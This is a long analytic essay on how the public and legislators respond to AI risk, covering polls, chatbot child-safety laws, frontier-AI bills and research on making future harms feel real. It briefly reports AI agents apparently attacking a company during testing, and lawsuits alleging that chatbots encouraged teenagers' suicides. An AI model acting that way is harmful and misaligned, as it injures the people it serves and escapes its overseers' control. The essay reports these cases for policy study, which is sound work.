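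People worried more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that, in a poll taken from 16 to 18 September, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to do harm. The public wanted to slow development but not stop it. Two months earlier, autonomous agents had been the most prominent example of AI doing damage, so if people had judged only by the latest example, agents should have worried them more. But people can recall many more cases of humans using tools to hurt each other, so the availability heuristic could explain either result.

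The October poll fits the availability heuristic better. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, compared with the 33% for extinction. AI agents had just hacked a company, so people had a recent example of hacking but none of human extinction. However, hacking is also far more probable than extinction on any sensible estimate, so people would rank the two this way even without bias.

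### The same questions, before and after

Pollsters can show whether concern rose only by asking the same question at least twice, and they have asked few questions about AI both before and after July 2026.

| Question | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | roughly 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |
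| The government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (October 2026) |
| I would oppose an AI data centre in my community (Quinnipiac) | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (September 2026) |

The question about humankind is the most useful one here because it is directly about AI getting out of control. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* describes the two results as roughly the same. In the fourteen months between them, AI agents attacked a company and the people who build AI warned that it might kill everyone, but the share of voters who believed it could did not noticeably change.

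Quinnipiac's figure on harm and good barely moved either, and the fall from 55% to 53% is well within the range of chance. This is weaker evidence because the question concerns daily life, and someone who became terrified of extinction in August could still find a chatbot useful for recipes. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The margin of error was three points, so that rise could also be chance.

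The answers that did change have other likely explanations. Between the two questions about military targets, the United States went to war with Iran, and most voters thought the war was a mistake, so people may have been thinking more about air strikes than about AI. Opposition to data centres rose during an election campaign in which candidates attacked them for their noise and their effect on electricity bills.

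The largest shift in opinion came before the attack. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 44% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 38% expected more good than harm. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share expecting more harm had risen by 11 points by March 2026. Other polls found the same trend. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a Gallup and Bentley University survey, published on 29 July 2026, in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year before. Most of those interviews probably took place before the attack became news.

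Worry about jobs is a plausible reason. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete* reports that the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, the largest rise in these polls. Jobs also came first in the message test. There was still little sign of mass unemployment, so people seem able to worry about a harm they have not yet suffered if they can picture it happening to them.

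Experience with AI has not calmed the public either, although the gambling experiments suggested that frequent use without mishap would make people less worried. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that use rose while opinions soured, and in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* the share of people who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years. These are national averages, so frequent users could still be calmer than other people.

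The prediction that warnings change few minds therefore holds up, but the three effects don't suggest the reason, which is that most Americans already agreed with the warning. At the start, about three in five thought AI could threaten humankind's future. That share would have been small if people tended to ignore any danger without victims or precedents. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 77% were concerned that AI would stir up political chaos and 71% that it would put too many people out of work permanently.

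The polls don't clearly support the prediction that concern rises briefly after a vivid incident, but they could easily have missed such a rise. Concern might have jumped in late July and faded by late September, when Quinnipiac next asked its question. A lasting rise of two or three points would also be hard to see. To detect a rise and a fall, pollsters need to ask the same question before the incident, soon after it and again some months later, and no question in the table was asked at all three times.

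### Does worry reach the ballot?

More Americans worry about AI than treat it as a top voting issue. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey published on 8 October in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Between 8 and 12 October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% named AI, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

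Although people could name as many issues as they liked, AI got fewer than half as many mentions as the economy. Trippenbach and colleagues describe similar results from surveys in five countries in June 2025, where AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

At the midterm elections on 3 November, 23% of voters in CNN's exit poll called "AI and data centers", an issue that had ranked low the year before, crucial to their vote. The wording combines two subjects, so voters worried about extinction and voters angry about a noisy data centre nearby would have given the same answer. When Gallup asked in October about the construction of data centres alone, 30% of registered voters rated it extremely important to their vote. The two polls used different scales, but the comparison means that everyone in CNN's 23% could have been thinking mainly about data centres.

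CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses the still narrower item "AI data centers" and reports that it was a major factor for over half of voters. That threshold is easy to meet, since roughly nine in ten voters said the same about government corruption and about the cost of living. When voters had to pick the single most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026).

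Fear of AI and dislike of data centres are partly connected. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who think it will help society were more open to one. Some people may oppose a data centre because it is the only part of AI their town council can act on. Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". Exit polls can't show how many of these voters would still object if the buildings were silent and cheap to run.

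So the prediction that worry would not make AI a salient issue for voters was mostly right. But this need not be because people felt too little. Voters can only use an election to reward or punish a position if the candidates' positions differ, and AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. Data centres were different, because candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made them a central part of their campaigns.

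Low efficacy, the sense that one can't do anything about a danger, may also limit the effect of warnings. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press about its poll, mentioned the film *Terminator* and expected self-driving trucks to take his job. He then said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He could already imagine the danger, and more vivid warnings would not give him a way to act on it.

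### Incident, warning or coverage?

Even if the polls had shown a clear rise in the autumn of 2026, nobody could say what had caused it. OpenAI and METR published their reports on the attack in late August, the Anthropic researcher resigned in early September, and the company heads made their appeals within days. Politico polled while those appeals were in the headlines, and CBS, Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac followed within two weeks. Journalists also covered the events together, as in the Straits Times report on the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which goes straight from the attack on Hugging Face to the resignation. Meanwhile, an election campaign was turning data centres into a party issue.

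The warnings also came from people most of the public doesn't trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of the people in the Politico poll thought the leaders believed their own warnings, while 26% thought they were advertising how powerful their products were. Sceptics can't dismiss an incident such as a break-in as marketing. To learn whether the attack made the warnings more believable, researchers would need to compare people who had heard about both with people who had heard about only one.

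To test whether an incident changes opinion, a pollster could interview a new sample about AI every week and compare answers from just before and just after the next incident, as the study of European terrorist attacks did. Comparing people who followed the news about AI with people who did not would not settle the question, because the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

An experiment would be more precise. Researchers could adapt Hoes and Gilardi's design, giving some people a report of the attack, some a warning from a company head, some both and some neither. They could survey everyone again a month later, and include a question that asks people to rank AI against other problems. This would test all three predictions at once, but not what makes people notice a story in the first place.

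## Do identified victims of chatbots win laws that predicted catastrophes do not?

Since 2024, American lawmakers have considered two kinds of AI bill. One protects children from chatbots, and its supporters include parents whose teenagers died by suicide after long conversations with one. The other is meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, so its supporters can cite forecasts but no victims. If legislators respond more to identified victims than to forecasts, the chatbot bills should have become law sooner, by larger margins and with stricter duties.

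The record up to late November 2026 only partly supports the idea that identified victims win laws that predicted catastrophes do not. California's first chatbot law passed by a larger majority than its first catastrophe law, and the chatbot laws interfere more with what companies sell. But bills about catastrophic risk became law about as quickly, and Congress had enacted neither kind.

### The families

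Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after an extended relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and the family alleges that the chatbot exploited him. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts.

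Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate committee in September 2025. According to CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching*, Raine told the senators that a homework helper had become a confidant and then encouraged his son's suicide. No verdict has confirmed the families' accounts. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that Character.AI settled with Setzer's family and others in January 2026 and that the Raines' case was still open in September.

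NPR also counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots but, as with public rescues, we mostly hear about the few cases that became famous. Juliana Montoya, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, before either Setzer or Raine. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, asked Colorado lawmakers to make chatbots safer for minors, but the national debate seems to have centred on the two boys.

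### The chatbot bills

In January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October. The law requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Companies must also direct users to help if they show signs of suicidal thoughts, and filter out sexual content for minors. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) calls it the first state law on companion chatbots with protections specifically for minors. Padilla told Tulfo and Liu that the issue hit close to home after Adam Raine's death, though Raine was still alive when Padilla introduced the bill.

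Consumer advocates consider SB 243 friendly to the industry, according to NPR. Hours after signing it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. That bill would have kept chatbots from anyone under 18 unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations (KPBS, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). Newsom said its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using such tools.

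Other states followed. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 464 bills in 49 states and the District of Columbia since 2025. Tulfo and Liu report that more than half of those states had enacted at least one by June 2026, and that lawsuits over children's deaths helped to start this wave. But the count includes bills about AI in health care, which have little to do with Setzer or Raine. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. She works for a technology think tank that dislikes many of them, so she had no reason to undercount. The parents may have won less than even the smaller figure suggests, since NPR found that technology companies had helped to draft many of the bills and that some of the new laws exempt most of the popular chatbots.

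California went further on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, which legislators had named Adam's Law. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that Maria Raine came to the event with a photograph of her son, and that OpenAI, the company she is suing, expressed support for the bill the same day.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes the duties, which replace those SB 243 imposed for minors. Companies must determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, they must assess its risks to children. By default, a child can use a chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits.

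New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law on 28 October. It bars chatbots from pretending to be human to minors or making them emotionally dependent, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Scary Mommy's *New York's New AI Law Prohibits Bots From Dangerous Behaviors With Minors* (2026). A technology trade association objected that the law restricts free speech and would deprive young people of access to education, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots für Minderjährige beschränkt*.

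The main chatbot bill in Congress is the GUARD Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to verify users' ages, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, despite what Hawley described to Fox News as a vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign. Bereaved parents watched the vote, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

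The GUARD Act still faced obstacles in the Senate. The Miami Herald reported that some senators were hesitant about the bill and that Senator Alex Padilla of California hoped to keep adjusting it. Ted Cruz had a rival bill that would give parents more control instead of setting strict limits on companies. The GUARD Act went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May, according to Congress Docket's *GUARD Act*, and in June it had no date for a vote.

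By November, senators were hoping to pass child-safety legislation as part of the annual defence bill. They had included a Hawley bill, separate from the GUARD Act, that would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). If the GUARD Act does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

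### The catastrophe bills

The first big attempt to legislate against an AI catastrophe failed. In February 2024, the month Setzer died, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Both houses passed it by roughly three to one, and Newsom vetoed it that September.

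In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it applied strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a risky setting. He did not say that victims had to come first, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". His stated objections were to the bill's design, though he may have had reasons he left out, as much of the industry it would have regulated is in his state.

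Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It applies to frontier models, the most capable ones, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law doesn't forbid companies from releasing a dangerous model.

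New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million. Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53, including dropping the ban and cutting the maximum fine to $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the state's new chatbot law.

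Legislators in Illinois and Utah also wrote frontier bills. Utah's bill, HB 286, would also have required companies to publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors were likely to use, but that provision did not save it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a state House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed".

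California added to its frontier AI rules on 9 September 2026, the day before Newsom signed Adam's Law. KPBS reports that the new laws, which Anthropic supported, require the state to write rules for independent organisations that evaluate the safety of AI models. The state must also keep a register of auditors, who have to be financially independent of the companies they audit.

Congress has many similar proposals. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. None of these proposals had become law by late November. *November 2026 US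 Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, was rewriting it and might go ahead without him.

The attack on Hugging Face led Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved. The bill would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might well not have applied to it. The bill was still in committee four months after it was introduced.

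### Speed, votes and duties

| Bill | Harm | Introduced | Result | Strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Catastrophe | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | No release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, California | Catastrophe | January 2025 | Signed, September 2025 | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York | Catastrophe | March 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
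| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Catastrophe | Summer 2026 | No vote; authors disagree | Federal power to suspend work on a model |
| SB 243, California | Chatbots | January 2025 | Signed, October 2025 | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
| AB 1064, California | Chatbots | February 2025 | Vetoed, October 2025 | No chatbots for minors unless companies can ensure they are safe |
| GUARD Act, Congress | Chatbots | October 2025 | Passed committee, April 2026 | No AI companions for minors |
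| Adam's Law, California | Chatbots | Early 2026 | Signed, September 2026 | Age checks and daily time limits for children |

The chatbot bills did not pass noticeably faster. SB 243 and SB 53 each took about nine months from introduction to signing, but this is little evidence of how anyone felt, because California's legislature finishes most of its business by mid-September and the governor then has a few weeks to sign. Each campaign also took about twenty months, counting from Setzer's death to the signing of SB 243 and from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53.

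The margins do differ in California, where the senate passed SB 243 by about ten to one and SB 53 by less than four to one. But New York's senate passed the RAISE Act almost unanimously without an identified victim to speak for it. The 22–0 vote on the GUARD Act is the most striking, but it took place in committee, where members can show support with little at stake. The Utah committee also voted unanimously for a bill that later failed.

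The laws differ most clearly in what they require of companies. Adam's Law and New York's chatbot law regulate how the product behaves, down to the number of minutes a child may use it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to write down what they are doing and report what goes wrong. California and New York both dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models before a governor would sign. This is what we would expect if victims win stricter laws.

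Cost to companies could also explain the difference. Limits on teenagers' use affect only some of a company's users, whereas a ban on releasing a frontier model could keep its main product off the market. Character.AI had already closed its open-ended chat to under-18s in 2025, so a rule about minors would have restricted little that it still wanted to do. Companies also supported milder bills of both kinds. OpenAI backed Adam's Law, and Anthropic backed SB 53 and the auditing laws.

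Newsom's vetoes suggest that industry opposition matters a good deal. He vetoed one strict bill about catastrophe and one about chatbots, both of which technology companies had opposed, and then signed milder versions of each. The deaths of Setzer and Raine were widely known in Sacramento by October 2025, but he still vetoed AB 1064, the chatbot bill. Two vetoes by one governor are weak evidence, but they suggest that a bill's success depends on how much it demands of companies rather than on whether it has an identified victim.

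### Laws that were ready to copy

Even without the deaths, legislators could have modeled chatbot laws on social media laws. Utah was the first state to regulate children's access to social media, and Arkansas, Louisiana, Ohio, Texas, Florida and New York followed, according to The Straits Times' *California enacts new curbs on social media for children*. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle states' claims that it had designed its platforms to addict children. Ambrose criticizes many chatbot bills for copying age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media law, but this copying also explains how dozens of states could produce bills so quickly.

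This makes it hard to isolate the effect of Setzer and Raine. Bereaved parents also backed social media laws, so identified victims may have helped create the precedent. Frontier bills had nothing similar to copy until SB 1047, and that bill mainly showed which provisions a governor would reject.

The campaign for social media regulation also shows that identified victims can fail to win a law. Senators first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, and parents whose children had died campaigned for it. It passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in 2024 but never became law. In 2026 the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 266 to 117, without the "duty of care" that would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. The Senate bill's main sponsors rejected that version. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*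 reports that Senator Rand Paul then blocked a quick vote on the Senate bill, arguing that a duty of care would push platforms into censorship. Hardly anyone in this dispute seems to doubt that the children matter, but they disagree about what a law should say, and publicizing more victims is unlikely to settle that.

### What a victim adds

The identifiable victim effect may not explain Adam's Law. In the charity experiments, people could give money to the person they had read about, but California can no longer help Adam Raine. The law protects children whom nobody can name, so they are statistical victims. If Raine's story won the law, sympathy for him carried over to them, which the experiments did not test. The effect has also mostly disappeared in large replications, which is another reason to look for a more ordinary explanation.

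Legislators may also respond to a death because it is evidence of danger. In 2022, a legislator could reasonably doubt that a chatbot would ever contribute to a teenager's suicide. If the families' allegations are true, it has happened at least a few times. Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington State's chatbot law, told Tulfo and Liu that "lives are being lost, so we have to act". Someone who cared no more about Raine than about any other child could say the same. A forecast of catastrophe doesn't provide that evidence, so legislators may move more slowly because they are less sure of the danger. Comparing the two kinds of bill can't separate this explanation from the availability heuristic or sympathy, since all three predict more action after a death.

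The victims' age also matters. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, and his family alleges in a lawsuit that Google's Gemini chatbot had also encouraged him to commit violence. Google says that Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline. He is as much an identified victim as Setzer or Raine, yet the strictest duties in the new laws protect only minors. Voters and legislators have long accepted rules for children that they would resent for themselves, and this may have influenced the laws more than the fact that the victims were identified.

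Identified victims or their families can also sue, whereas nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. This advantage doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Lawsuits make private chat logs public, cost companies money and give them a reason to prefer clear rules to 75 separate court cases.

Hawley seems to think about AI largely in these terms. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, he proposed making companies liable for damage their AI agents cause. He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and that it was time to hold companies accountable "rather than all of this talk about the end of the world", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A liability rule might still deter some of the carelessness that could lead to a catastrophe. But it works by making companies pay afterwards, which is no use if the damage exceeds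 what any company could pay or if nobody survives to be compensated.

Child protection has a privileged place in the argument over who should regulate AI. The White House has resisted most regulation, yet its legislative framework of March 2026 endorsed protections for minors. The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers about risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but it would not affect state laws that protect minors. If Congress passed that version, it could override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act while leaving Adam's Law in force.

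It is hard to tell from comparing states whether victims are responsible for these laws. If a local death moves legislators, California, Florida and Colorado should have acted earlier or more strictly than similar states where no family had gone public. But Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington all introduced bills that largely follow California's text, and lawmakers everywhere could watch the same Senate testimony. With bills in 49 states, almost no state without one is left for comparison.

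## How can a future harm be made to feel real, and what does that cost?

People who want restraint on AI have to get others to care about a harm before it has happened, so they have nothing like the photograph that Maria Raine brought to the signing of Adam's Law. Charities face a milder version of this problem when they ask donors to care about thousands of strangers, and anti-nuclear campaigners faced a closer one in the 1980s. Researchers have tested some of the techniques these groups used. A few raise donations or worry, at least for a while, but they rarely make people respond to the size of a harm. A vivid picture of a danger also doesn't show which policy would prevent it.

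### Making a crowd feel like one victim

One remedy is to present many victims as a single unit, as Västfjäll and colleagues did with their family of eight. Smith, Faro and Burson (2013) tested this in *More for the Many*. Participants gave more to needy children described as a family than to children with no such connection, and more to endangered animals when they were shown moving in unison. However, seeing a group as a unit made judgments of it more extreme in both directions, so it reduced sympathy for victims with bad traits.

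Humanity is about as complete a unit as there could be. But Yudkowsky noticed that some people respond to the idea of extinction by saying that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive, and presenting everyone as one unit might strengthen that reaction too.

Another remedy is to ask donors how much they would hypothetically give to one person in a needy group before asking how much they would give to the whole group. In *Unit Asking*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) found that this considerably increased donations to the group, in both real and imagined fundraisers. It works because people tend to ignore numbers but like to be consistent. Someone might offer $10 whether an appeal mentions one child or twenty, but if they have already said $10 for one, they will feel stingy offering $10 for twenty.

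Unit asking makes people more generous without making them more sensitive to scale. In *Investigating (Sequential) Unit Asking* (2023), Maier, Caviola and colleagues found that the extra question gave donations a single boost that did not grow with group size. Coleman and colleagues' question about a city of a million also had a limited effect, changing the odds people named but not their priorities.

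Lim and DeSteno (2020) reported in *Past Adversity Protects Against the Numeracy Bias in Compassion* that people who had lived through more hardship kept their compassion as the number of victims rose, apparently because they were more confident that they could help. Raising other people's confidence that they could help had a similar effect.

In *Pseudoinefficacy* (2015), Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga found that people felt less good about helping a child when they were also reminded of children they could not help. The researchers regard this discouragement as irrational because the child they could help needed them just as much.

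One suggested remedy for numbing is to leave out the total number of victims. A charity feeding one village can do this without misleading anybody, but people who worry about extinction would lose most of their case, which is the number of deaths. They also have a harder time honestly raising people's sense of efficacy, the belief that their actions will help. A donor who doubts that $5 will buy a child's meals may simply be wrong, but a truck driver who doubts that he can control AI has good reason to.

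### Charts, faces and both together

Designers have tried to show both the total and the individual, commonly by giving each victim a separate dot or human figure instead of combining them into a bar. Earlier studies found that this has little or no effect on how much people feel or give.

In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) tested a fuller combination of stories and data. They used United Nations material on hunger and displacement in Somalia to make three videos, each about five and a half minutes long. One told the stories of individuals and families with photographs, one presented maps and charts, and one alternated between the two. Each of 460 people watched one video, rated their feelings from 1 to 5, and could then give away any part of a $2 bonus.

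| Video | Average gift | How upset viewers felt |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | $1.02 | 3.4 |
| Charts | $0.86 | 3.1 |
| Stories and charts | $0.75 | 3.2 |

The only statistically reliable difference in donations was between the video of stories and the video that mixed stories with charts. The charts alone may have numbed people slightly or not at all. A loss of feeling doesn't explain why the mixed video drew the smallest donations, since its viewers were about as upset as those who saw only charts. Lee-Robbins and Adar suggest that a video that keeps switching between people and data may seem like several messages instead of one.

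The result resembles that of the third Rokia study, in which adding famine figures to the girl's story lowered donations. It makes that finding a little more credible, though the researchers had planned for 528 participants and excluded 86 for poor answers or unusual timings.

A newer design lets people move between the total and the individuals at their own pace. *From Statistics to Individuals* (Chauvergne, Hachet and colleagues, 2026) presents a virtual-reality display about women killed in France in 2022, each with a partner or former partner suspected of killing her. The user starts with a bar chart of the victims' ages. Zooming in breaks the bars into squares, one for each woman, and the squares become life-sized figures. The user can walk among the figures, read about each woman and look around the neighbourhood where she died.

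Most of the 12 people who tried the display described strong feelings, including horror, sadness and anger. One said the crowd made her realise how many women had died, the combination of feeling and scale that the designers wanted. But two felt helpless, and others found the display morbid or voyeuristic. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and did not compare the display with an ordinary chart or a written story. They interviewed people about the experience but did not test whether anyone took any action afterwards.

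Where they had photographs, the designers chose figures that resembled the real women. One participant stopped looking at the figures when he learned that the match was only approximate. The victims of a future catastrophe would all be invented, and viewers who were told this might stop looking too.

### What *The Day After* changed

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, is the best-studied attempt to make a future catastrophe vivid. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. It follows farmers, students and a doctor who survive the explosions and then sicken as society collapses.

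Almost everyone involved expected the film to change minds. After an early viewing, Hopkins (1983) warned in a White House memo, *The Day After*, that it "could have a significant effect on public opinion". Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that one group hoped to "unleash the power trapped behind people's psychic numbing and despair", a phrase that borrows directly from Lifton's idea. Conservatives feared that the film would cause panic and weaken support for deterrence.

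Later writers often say that the film *The Day After* did change opinion. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018) credits it with "a major role" in shaping American views of nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that made an issue more prominent and mobilised the public.

The surveys don't support the claim that the film changed people's views on policy. Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast that evening. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that views of armaments and nuclear war stayed much the same, apart from an unexpected rally in President Reagan's favour. Overpeck cites a university poll, possibly the same one, that found no change in support for the nuclear freeze. In another poll he mentions, more people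 supported Reagan's nuclear policies after the film, and more thought nuclear war unlikely.

Support for a freeze had little room to rise. By 1982 polls had found as many as eight in ten Americans in favour of one, so the film mostly told people what they already believed, as warnings about AI did in 2026. Viewers also judged the film by their existing politics. A news programme followed two couples, one in favour of deterrence and the other in favour of a freeze. All four people thought the film argued against deterrence, but the pro-deterrence couple dismissed it as propaganda and the pro-freeze couple hoped it would wake people up.

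Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, nuclear war was more salient to people, and they thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. They were also less confident that their own political actions could help to prevent a war, yet said they were more likely to take part in anti-nuclear activities.

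Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity about it also had an effect, which is plausible. But Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks three days after the broadcast, and comparing everyone's answers before and after can't separate the film's effect from that of other news.

Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, compared polls from the whole period. The share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51% in June 1983 to 59% in September, probably in part because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September. In December, after the film aired, it was 60%. That month 18% named a nuclear issue as the country's main concern, compared with an average of 9% across that year's polls, though 52% named the economy. These figures suggest that the film made nuclear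 issues more salient for a time but did not add to the worry most people already felt.

The higher intentions do not seem to have led to much action either. Crossen and colleagues checked messages to the White House, Congress and anti-nuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new campaign. Freeze groups held vigils and meetings around the broadcast, but they had organised these themselves.

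The film may have mattered more for its effect on Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month early and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, sharply reversed his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan kept his plan to put new missiles in Europe and pressed for faster research on his proposed missile defence, which he considered the best hope of preventing a war. Both could be right, since the arms talks resumed more than a year later, but Craig's claim is hard to test because so much else happened that autumn.

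Even if the film moved Reagan, his sadness did not determine which policy he chose. Freeze campaigners expected anyone who saw the horror of nuclear war to oppose the weapons, but Reagan thought the answer was a missile shield.

### Scenarios and talks about AI

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is perhaps the closest written equivalent of *The Day After* for AI. It describes accelerating AI progress month by month, and in one of its two endings AI kills everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues argue, without testing the claim, that such scenarios get media attention but don't lead the public to act. They do show that few people searched online for "AI extinction", and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. But a scenario that influenced a hundred officials would hardly show up in search data.

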